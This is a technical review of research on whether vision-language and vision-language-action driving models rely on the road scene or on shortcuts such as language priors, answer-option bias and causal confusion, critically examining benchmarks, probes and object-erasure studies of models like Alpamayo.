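| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy at night | Accuracy on clear days | Answers changed by weather | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy on negated questions |
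|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 80.2% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 79.6% | 69.4% | 28.1% | 21.5% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 75.5% | 67.6% | 39.3% | 19.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 34.2% | 13.2% | 73.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 27.9% | 12.9% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 93.1% | 78.7% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 44.2% |

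The published figures imply that about 54% of the correct answers were "no", so a model that always said "no" would score 54%.

The blank pictures should provide the clearest evidence of a language prior, but the main paper reports no scores for them. Gangisetty and colleagues mention "strong no-image performance" and describe models that confidently recommended an action without a picture. Without the scores, readers cannot tell how much of the 78.3% a model could have achieved from the wording alone.

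The paper interprets the modest effect of weather as a sign of weak visual grounding. But some answers should stay the same, since a traffic light is still there when it rains. The paper does not report how often the correct answer changed, so there is no ideal rate to compare with the models' rates. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was about 12 percentage points less accurate than LLaVA-OneVision.

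Rewording a question should never change the answer, so it provides a rough baseline. Moondream changed its answers more often when the wording changed than when the weather did, which suggests that it largely ignored the weather. For the other five models, weather had a larger effect than wording, by about 7 to 21 points, so they must have used the picture to some extent.

In the weather figures, InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is lower than its rates for fog (30.9%), rain (31.5%) and snow (28.8%), so it cannot be their average. An image generator added the snow and may also have altered other parts of the scene.

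### Night, negation and fixed answers

All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days, although clear scenes are easier to see. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that "yes" is more often the correct answer at night, because drivers need headlights and lower speeds, and that the models exploit this link.

A language prior could explain Moondream's result. It was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 46.5% of those whose answer was "no", so it answered "yes" too often. If "yes" is usually the correct answer for night scenes, Moondream would do well on them without using the image.

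SmolVLM had the opposite bias, scoring 43.8% on "yes" questions and 85.8% on "no" questions, but it also did better at night. If neither model had used the picture, having more "yes" questions at night should have helped Moondream and hurt SmolVLM. SmolVLM therefore probably said "yes" more often when the picture was dark, which would require using it.

That could be a visual shortcut or sound reasoning. Darkness is a good reason to turn on the headlights, and if "yes" is correct for nearly every question about a night scene, always answering "yes" may be the best policy. It would be a shortcut if darkness also made the model report a pedestrian on an empty road. Removing a pedestrian from a dark picture would test this, but the study includes no such edit and no attribution maps. It also has only 17 night pictures and 24 clear ones, so InternVL3's gap of 3 points could easily be due to the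 choice of pictures.

The results for negated questions reveal a different fault, which is misreading the question. A model that ignored "not" would get the negated question wrong whenever it got the original right, and vice versa. If Moondream did this, it would score 39.9% on the negated questions, close to its actual 36.6%. LLaVA-OneVision would score 21.7%, but it scored 44.2%, so it took some account of the negation. Misreading a question is a language error and does not show that a model answered without the picture.

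The study also includes junctions, where InternVL3 did best with 80.2%. Moondream answered 82.1% of the questions about visible objects correctly but only 34.0% of those about hazards. On another 200 road scenes, with questions about positions, predictions and plans, Moondream was right on 92.3% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 14.2% of those whose correct answer was "no". It evidently answered "yes" to almost everything, the clearest sign of a language prior in the study.

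Judging from the published accuracies, about three quarters of the correct answers in that set were "no". Always answering "no" would therefore have scored about 75%, higher than every model except Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 78.8%.

Gangisetty and colleagues also asked some models to explain their mistakes. The explanations often cited general safety advice or hazards that were not in the picture, such as a wet road. These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases in which the models had failed.

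### Wrong options that give away the right one

In multiple-choice tests, the options can also reveal the answer. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this at Zoox, a self-driving car company, in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. Their questions ask which manoeuvre a road user performs in a ten-second top-down clip. Gemini 2.5 turned each clip's label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong options.

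The researchers inspected a sample by hand to rule out obvious giveaways, such as the length of the options. They then trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the questions and tested it with the video blanked out. On questions without an "agent not visible" option, it still chose the correct answer 91.9% of the time, 66.9 points above chance. With the video, its accuracy on the full test was 93.8%.

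Testing models that lacked this training would have revealed much less of the problem. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 38.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.6%.

Kulgod and colleagues fixed most of the problem by replacing the model-written wrong options with the correct answers to clips of other manoeuvres, changing only the road user's identifier. All the options then came from the same process, so their style no longer distinguished the correct one. After training on the new questions, the model scored 27.9% without video, 2.9 points above chance.

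Its accuracy with video was 75.7%, well below the original 93.8%, which suggests that the wording had inflated the first result. Accuracy rose to 92.1% when they also trained the vision encoder and withheld the answer options from many examples early in training, so that the model had to produce an answer itself. Without video, this version scored 29.9%.

The experiment tested one small model on one task, and overhead clips are unusual input for a vision-language model. But it shows how a model can gain points on a driving benchmark by reading the answer options instead of using the video, even after people have checked the questions.

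### Scenes that lack the necessary evidence

A blank picture is an artificial test. On the road, a camera more often shows only part of what a driver needs. For example, a single frame can show a car without revealing whether it is moving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this problem with 20,151 questions. Each question comes with two sets of real camera frames, one sufficient to answer it and one insufficient. The model should decline to answer when given the insufficient set.

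Five open models with up to 12 billion parameters answered in 30% to 71% of the cases where they should have declined because the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 83.2% of the questions about motion when it had enough evidence, but it both answered correctly with enough evidence and declined without it on only 1.1% of them. It marked all the relevant regions for 52.2% of these questions. A model can therefore identify the right car but fail to recognize when the frames don't show how it is moving.

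Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on such pairs, which reduced unsupported answers to below 2% and raised accuracy with sufficient evidence to between 82% and 84%. This suggests that answering without evidence is partly a tendency that training can change. However, the models might have learned another shortcut, such as declining to answer whenever they receive fewer frames.

### Failing to see or failing to use

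A model may answer a question about a road scene incorrectly because it did not detect the relevant object, or because it detected the object but did not use it. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; previously *AutoDriDM*) uses 6,650 questions about objects, whole scenes and driving decisions to compare these steps. GPT-4.1 identified the state of a specified object 73.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.0% of the time. Its lowest score was 46.4%, for recognising special circumstances such as roadworks.

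For the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, correlations between scores on different tasks were weak, mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. Tang and colleagues conclude that better perception does not reliably lead to better decisions. This is limited evidence that the models fail to use what they detect, because a decision may depend on something the perception questions did not cover.

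Their test with 60 pairs of very similar scenes is more relevant to shortcuts. For almost all the models, the share of pairs with two correct decisions was lower than the square of the accuracy on single pictures, which is the share expected if errors were independent. If the two scenes in each pair required different actions, a model that always gave the same action for both could be right on half of the pictures but would never get both right, while independent errors would give 25%. This could come from a visual shortcut, if the model responds to the general look of the scene, or from a language prior, because the question is the same for both pictures.

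In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's indicator lights was on. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect this difference from a model's final internal activations, and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers.

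In the table, the pedestrian in the question about the side of the road is 10 metres away, and everything else is 5 metres away. DriveFusionQA is a model that its developers trained further on driving scenes.

| Question | InternVL3.5, answer | InternVL3.5, probe | Qwen3-VL, answer | Qwen3-VL, probe | DriveFusionQA, answer | DriveFusionQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 87.0% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
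| Which indicator light is on? | 50.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 98.0% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0% | 63.0% | 45.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 66.6% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50.0% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 79.4% |

Theodoridis and colleagues found both perceptual and cognitive failures. In a perceptual failure, the model and a probe trained on its activations both do badly, as they did on the pedestrian's direction. In a cognitive failure, the probe succeeds but the model does not. A probe could predict the state of the truck's indicator lights almost perfectly from InternVL3.5's activations, but the model's answers were exactly 50% correct, no better than guessing. A model that always said "left" or always said "right" would get the same score, so a language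 prior could be overriding the visual information.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from hundreds of labelled examples of each task. To check whether the models could use what the probe found, the researchers shifted the activations along the direction the probe had learned. This usually changed the model's description as expected, for example by removing a pedestrian, so the information could influence what the model wrote. Some of the cognitive failures may occur simply because the model spreads its probability over several versions of the right word and ends up choosing a wrong one.

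Information about the indicator lights also became harder to recover with distance. At 20 metres or more, the vision encoder retained too little detail for the language model to work out which light was on. A model that answers perfectly at 5 metres could therefore still fail to perceive a distant signal.

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) is less helpful for judging whether models use the road scene. Cheng and Li added blur, darkness and obstructions to street photographs and tested CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL. They report severe failures on the degraded photographs, but error rates were already high on the clean ones. CLIP missed at least one safety-critical object in 94% of the clean photographs, and Qwen2-VL did so in 72%.

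Cheng and Li marked all of Qwen2-VL's answers about whether it was safe to proceed as wrong in the clean cases. But the software could read a decision in only 4% of those answers, and they counted unclear answers as failures, so the result doesn't show whether the model failed to see a hazard, failed to use it, or just answered in the wrong format.

### Larger models and models built for driving

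A model's size alone does not determine whether it uses the road scene. When asked about other road users in DriveBench, GPT-4o was as accurate with a black picture as with a real one, while Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell by 36.5 points with the black picture. Both models are now old. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that the best commercial model tested, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57%, compared with 62.5% for people. GPT-4o scored 42%, below the smaller GPT-4o-mini at 55%.

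*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) provides the best evidence that a current frontier model can use a road scene. Four models steered a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the halfway point. General knowledge about driving is not enough to follow the cones, so Astra must have relied on the camera frames. The result does not show which parts of the frames it used, or whether it would make the same errors in traffic as smaller models.

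A frontier model's success also may not carry over to the models that run inside cars. Theodoridis and colleagues studied only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters because on-board computers are limited. Their results for DriveFusionQA show that training on driving scenes does not necessarily fix the problem. It also did not fix the problem for Dolphins, another driving model, which received a higher grade in DriveBench for its driving advice without the picture (61.0) than with it (52.9).

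Researchers have also begun asking questions of models that plan a car's movements. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a vision-language-action model that can both answer questions and plan a path. Its answers are only indirect evidence about its driving, because a model could describe a scene from general knowledge and still plan its path from the image, or the reverse.

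## Removing objects from a driving model's view

A driving model must produce a path as well as answers. Developers usually train it by imitation, recording human drivers and adjusting the network until its output matches what the drivers did. This allows a kind of shortcut that is absent from photo collections, because a driver's actions leave traces in the network's next inputs.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard as well as the road can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. In a 200-frame recording where the driver brakes once, for 20 frames, and the light follows one frame behind, the rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 99% of frames. It is wrong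 only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. But a car driven by this rule would never brake, because nothing would turn the light on. This mistake, treating an effect of the driver's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

The dashboard is only an example, but de Haan and colleagues also measured the problem in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, a network trained with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They cite a similar result from simulated driving. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it got about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

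*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard. One of its examples is a network that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Removing objects from the image cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because the cue is in the car's motion data.

### Scoring whole objects with PixelSHAP

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) mapped the image regions that influenced the output of PilotNet, a network that turned camera images into steering angles. On a crowded street, though, a pixel map can blend a pedestrian with a van behind them.

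PixelSHAP scores whole objects in an image. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) introduced it for general images, and *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applied it to road scenes. The method outlines the objects, hides different combinations of them, and measures how much the model's written answer changes. Each object's score is its SHAP value, the average change in the answer when that object is added, taken over the possible orders of adding the objects. To hide an object, the method covers the box around it and restores any neighbouring objects that the box overlaps.

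In a test on 250 road photographs, annotators picked an object at random and wrote a question that depended on it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 63.8% of cases for GPT-4o and 48.9% for LLaVA-1.5. Always choosing the largest object would have been right in 38.4% of cases. But the test measures agreement with the annotators, so if a model relied on a shortcut such as the crosswalk and PixelSHAP correctly ranked it first, the test would count that as an error.

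The masks cause another problem, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Blacking out part of a picture removes information, but it also adds black shapes that are rare in the network's training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces their example of a flatworm photograph. A ResNet-50 misclassified it, for example as a crossword puzzle, whether they removed important, unimportant or random patches. A vision transformer was much less affected. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* acknowledges that its masks can alter image statistics, especially in scenes with more than 15 objects.

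### Erasing objects from 210 scenes

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) replaced the masks with realistic edits and measured the planned path instead of the written answer. They applied this method, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. According to the design paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model normally receives images from several cameras at several moments, along with the car's recent motion. It writes a short line of reasoning, then plans a path of 64 points covering about six seconds.

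The pictures came from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Panda and colleagues took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects from each drive and kept 210 of them. Software outlined every object, and an image generator erased one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited pictures, about 15 per scene.

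Alpamayo 1 samples several possible paths for each picture, so the researchers averaged them before comparing. If p̄ₜ is the average position at point t of the path and T is the number of points, then

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖, FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖.

The average deviation (AD) is the mean distance between matching points on the paths before and after the edit, and the final deviation (FD) is the distance between their last points. Suppose the original path has three points, 4, 8 and 12 metres straight ahead. After the edit, the points are 4 metres ahead, 9 metres ahead, and 15 metres ahead but 4 metres to the left. The distances between matching points are 0, 1 and √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres, so AD is 2 metres and FD is 5 metres.

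Neither number measures the direction of a change. Erasing a red light should make the planned path longer, but shortening the path by the same amount would give the same score. Averaging the sampled paths can also hide a change. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through it. If every path went straight after the edit, the average could stay the same and the score could be zero.

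### Which objects moved the path

The table gives the results for the main kinds of object. The first column is calculated from the published counts.

| Object | Share of all objects | Ranked first in its scene | Mean AD | Mean FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 51.1% | 37.1% of scenes | 0.348 m | 0.984 m |
| Person | 19.7% | 22.9% | 0.458 m | 1.318 m |
| Traffic light | 17.3% | 19.5% | 0.482 m | 1.399 m |
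| Truck | 6.0% | 14.3% | 0.505 m | 1.419 m |
| Bus | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.663 m | 1.889 m |
| Fire hydrant | 0.6% | 0% | 0.540 m | 1.454 m |
| Umbrella | 0.7% | 0% | 0.284 m | 0.759 m |

Cars ranked first most often, but they make up half of the objects, so they ranked first less often than they would have by chance. People and traffic lights ranked first about as often as expected by chance. Only trucks and buses ranked first clearly more often than that.

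The results for hydrants and umbrellas are a reason to interpret the averages cautiously. There were only 17 hydrants and 20 umbrellas, but erasing a hydrant moved the path further on average than erasing a person, even though a hydrant seldom gives a driver a reason to change course. Erasing an umbrella moved the path about four fifths as far as erasing a car, which suggests that much of the movement measured for cars may have nothing to do with cars.

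The result for traffic lights is more encouraging. Software could identify the colour of 119 of the 531 lights. Erasing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average, and erasing a green one shifted it by 0.229 metres. One would hope for a larger shift with red lights, since a driver stops for a red light and would usually carry on if a green one were missing. But the difference may also arise because red and green lights appear in different situations, and any edit might affect the path of a car waiting at a junction differently from that of a car moving through it.

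### How much of the ranking is noise

Panda and colleagues ran the experiment with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects had the same AD rank in all three runs, and 39.7% of those that ranked in the top three stayed there.

The rankings' stability is poor but far better than chance. If 15 objects in a scene were ranked at random, an object would keep its exact rank through three runs about 0.4% of the time (1/15²), and an object in the top three would stay there 4% of the time. The average gap between an object's best and worst rank was 4.7, compared with about 7.5 for random rankings. Something about each edit therefore had a repeatable effect, although the rank of any single object is unreliable.

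That repeatable effect may come partly from the size of the edit. Objects ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, those ranked second covered 13,932, and those ranked below fifth covered fewer than 5,000. Some link with size is reasonable, because a nearby truck matters more to a driver than a distant one. But removing a larger object also leaves a larger area for the image generator to fill in. *What Do They See?* lacks a control that would help separate these explanations, such as erasing and refilling an equally large patch of empty road. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as a similar control in X-rays.

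It also doesn't report how many paths the model sampled, or how far the path moves when the model runs again on an unedited picture. That movement could be large. If the endpoints of the sampled paths varied along the road with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the model sampled six paths, the averages from two independent runs on the same picture would differ by about 0.9 metres on average. The mean final deviation for cars was 0.984. Using the same seed for both pictures would remove some of this noise, but not necessarily all.

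The comparison with the human driver's real path shows no clear signal either. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the real one in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but small random changes in the path would have produced the same figure.

The model was also working under unusual conditions. To isolate the front camera, the researchers set the images from all the other cameras to zero, so although their edits avoid black patches in the front view, the rest of the model's visual input was black. They also supplied one still picture instead of a sequence, and in a still picture a pedestrian stepping into the road can look much like one stepping back.

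### The tennis racket

In one scene, the object with the largest effect was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues also report that a light whose signal the camera could not see ranked above the car directly ahead, and that a pedestrian who had finished crossing ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. They present such cases as typical.

The racket could be a shortcut if rackets, or things that look like them, tended to appear with a particular manoeuvre in the training data, but one racket is not enough to show this. The 3,062 objects included 66 of rare kinds, such as benches, suitcases and stop signs. These 66 ranked first in three scenes (two stop signs and the racket), fewer than the four or five expected if every object had been equally likely to rank first. A detection program supplied the label, so the object may not have been a racket.

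Noise is therefore the better explanation for now. A better test would repeat the edit with many seeds, erase a patch of the same size beside the racket as a control, and paste the racket into other street scenes. If the path moved in the same direction each time the racket appeared, and did not move for the control patch, the shortcut would be real.

Such tests also need a standard for which objects should matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides one for nuScenes. An object is active if removing it during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, has no effect yet but could have one within half a second. Anything else is a distractor. A model that consistently changed its path when a distractor was removed would be a much better candidate for shortcut learning than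 one with a surprising object at the top of a single ranking.

### Erasing an object from every camera

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects more thoroughly. They took the object that the model's reasoning gave as the cause of its manoeuvre and erased it from every camera and frame in which it appeared. People checked the outlines, and the researchers discarded edits that left evidence behind, such as the glow of an erased car's tail lights. Each comparison used the same seed before and after the edit. They tested 164 objects with Alpamayo-R1 and 157 with its successor, Alpamayo-1.5.

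The models' new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, so it did depend on the images. However, the planned path did not always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to move right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, its reasoning was to move left because of another vehicle, but the planned path was almost the same. Manalu and colleagues base this part of the study on inspection and examples, and do not report the average change in path in metres.

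Even on unedited scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases. The measure is crude, since a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. But AutoVLA, another driving model, passed the same check in 66 of 74 cases on the same dataset. For the Alpamayo models, a sensible explanation that mentions the relevant pedestrian is therefore little evidence that the pedestrian affected the path.

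Manalu and colleagues found that blanking all the cameras moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 3.24 metres on average. Erasing a car in Panda and colleagues' experiment moved the path about a ninth as far, although the two studies used different scenes and inputs.

### Inside Alpamayo 1

Alpamayo 1 has a vision encoder, a language model, and a trajectory expert that turns the language model's output into a path. Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for the original and edited pictures. At each layer, they computed 1 minus the cosine between the two sets of activations, which is zero if both point in the same direction.

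In the language model, the difference between the two versions was nearly flat for the first 15 layers and then grew, mostly for buses and trucks. At the last token, which summarises the scene before the trajectory expert takes over, the difference peaked around layers 20 to 25 and then shrank to a median of only 0.0002 at the handover. The researchers suggest that the model has a strong scene prior, an expectation based on the general character of the scene, which makes the two versions similar again whichever object is missing.

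If they are right, the model may plan for "a busy junction" more than for the particular people and cars in it. That would resemble how some vision-language models report a hydrant because the picture shows a street. It would be a shortcut if the model planned the usual path through a junction even when an unusual object required a different path. But the study chose the most crowded frame of each drive, where removing one car among many should often make little difference. Sparse scenes with a single important object would be a better test.

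Other parts of the internal analysis are less reliable. In the vision encoder, the reported differences are negative and about 10⁻⁷ in size. A negative difference would require a cosine above 1, which is impossible, so these values are probably rounding errors. Erasing a bus should change the activations at the patches that showed it, so differences this close to zero suggest that the measurement failed at this stage.

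The researchers also sorted the edits into four groups, according to whether the changes in the handover token and in the path's accuracy were above or below their medians. In about 17% of cases, the path's accuracy changed noticeably although the handover token hardly changed. They conclude that the object influenced the path by another route through the model. That may be true, but random variation in the sampled paths would produce the same pattern.

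### A robot with conflicting cues

An experiment on robot arms shows that the internal evidence is much clearer when researchers know the cue. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks in which a visual cue always matched the instruction. In one simulation, the background was brown when the instruction was to put a block on the left and white when it was to put the block on the right. They then swapped the cues. A robot told to put the block on the left against a white background should still go left if it follows the instruction, but will go right if it uses the shortcut.

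When the cue was the camera's viewpoint, a model called π₀ attempted the wrong task in 99% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of those trials.

To trace the cue, the researchers compared the model's internal state h with its average state for each of the two training situations:

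m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

Here c_task is the average for the situation with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the one with the same visual cue. A positive m means the state h is closer to c_cue than to c_task. For example, if h is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and the two averages are 4 units apart, m is 0.5. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, m predicted well how often the robot used the shortcut.

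They then blocked information from one source at a time, such as the image or the instruction, at a single layer and measured the change in m. The image pushed the state towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the instruction pushed it back only weakly or even pushed it further towards the cue.

Their remedy trains the visual part of the network to make the task hard to identify from the image, so the instruction becomes more dependable. With it, π₀'s shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and its success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose the strength of the remedy partly by its results on swapped trials. The remedy also failed in one of three training runs of π₀.₅, a related model. A simpler remedy that penalised attention to the image left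 π₀ with a shortcut rate of 68%, which is further evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to what a model uses.

The same approach could test Alpamayo 1 for causal confusion. Researchers could pair a scene that requires braking with a motion history that suggests driving on, then block each input in turn to see which one determines the path.

### Driver assistance on the road

No attribution study of a driver assistance system already in customers' cars appears to be public. In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) examined a prototype world model, a network that predicts what comes next. In a traffic simulator, it predicted what a pedestrian near a crossing would see. The researchers compared its relevance maps with maps of where people look. The places that drew people's attention scored 0.53 standard deviations above the average of the model's map. This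 modest match measures whether the map looks sensible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. They also found abnormal predictions that could matter for safety.

The closest thing to a study of a commercial system is *TuringPAI* (2026), in which the carmaker XPeng's Foundation Model Team describes a driving model the company plans to install in its vehicles. The team computed Integrated Gradients maps for the planned path over seven cameras, mainly to check whether compressing the images had removed important cues. In a daytime left turn, the high scores were on the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. At night, they were on a traffic signal and on the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle in front, with weaker scores in the dark surroundings.

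These are sensible places, but the main text shows only two scenes, and the team did not edit any objects to test the maps. The night scene is the weaker evidence, because dark areas score close to zero if the baseline is black.
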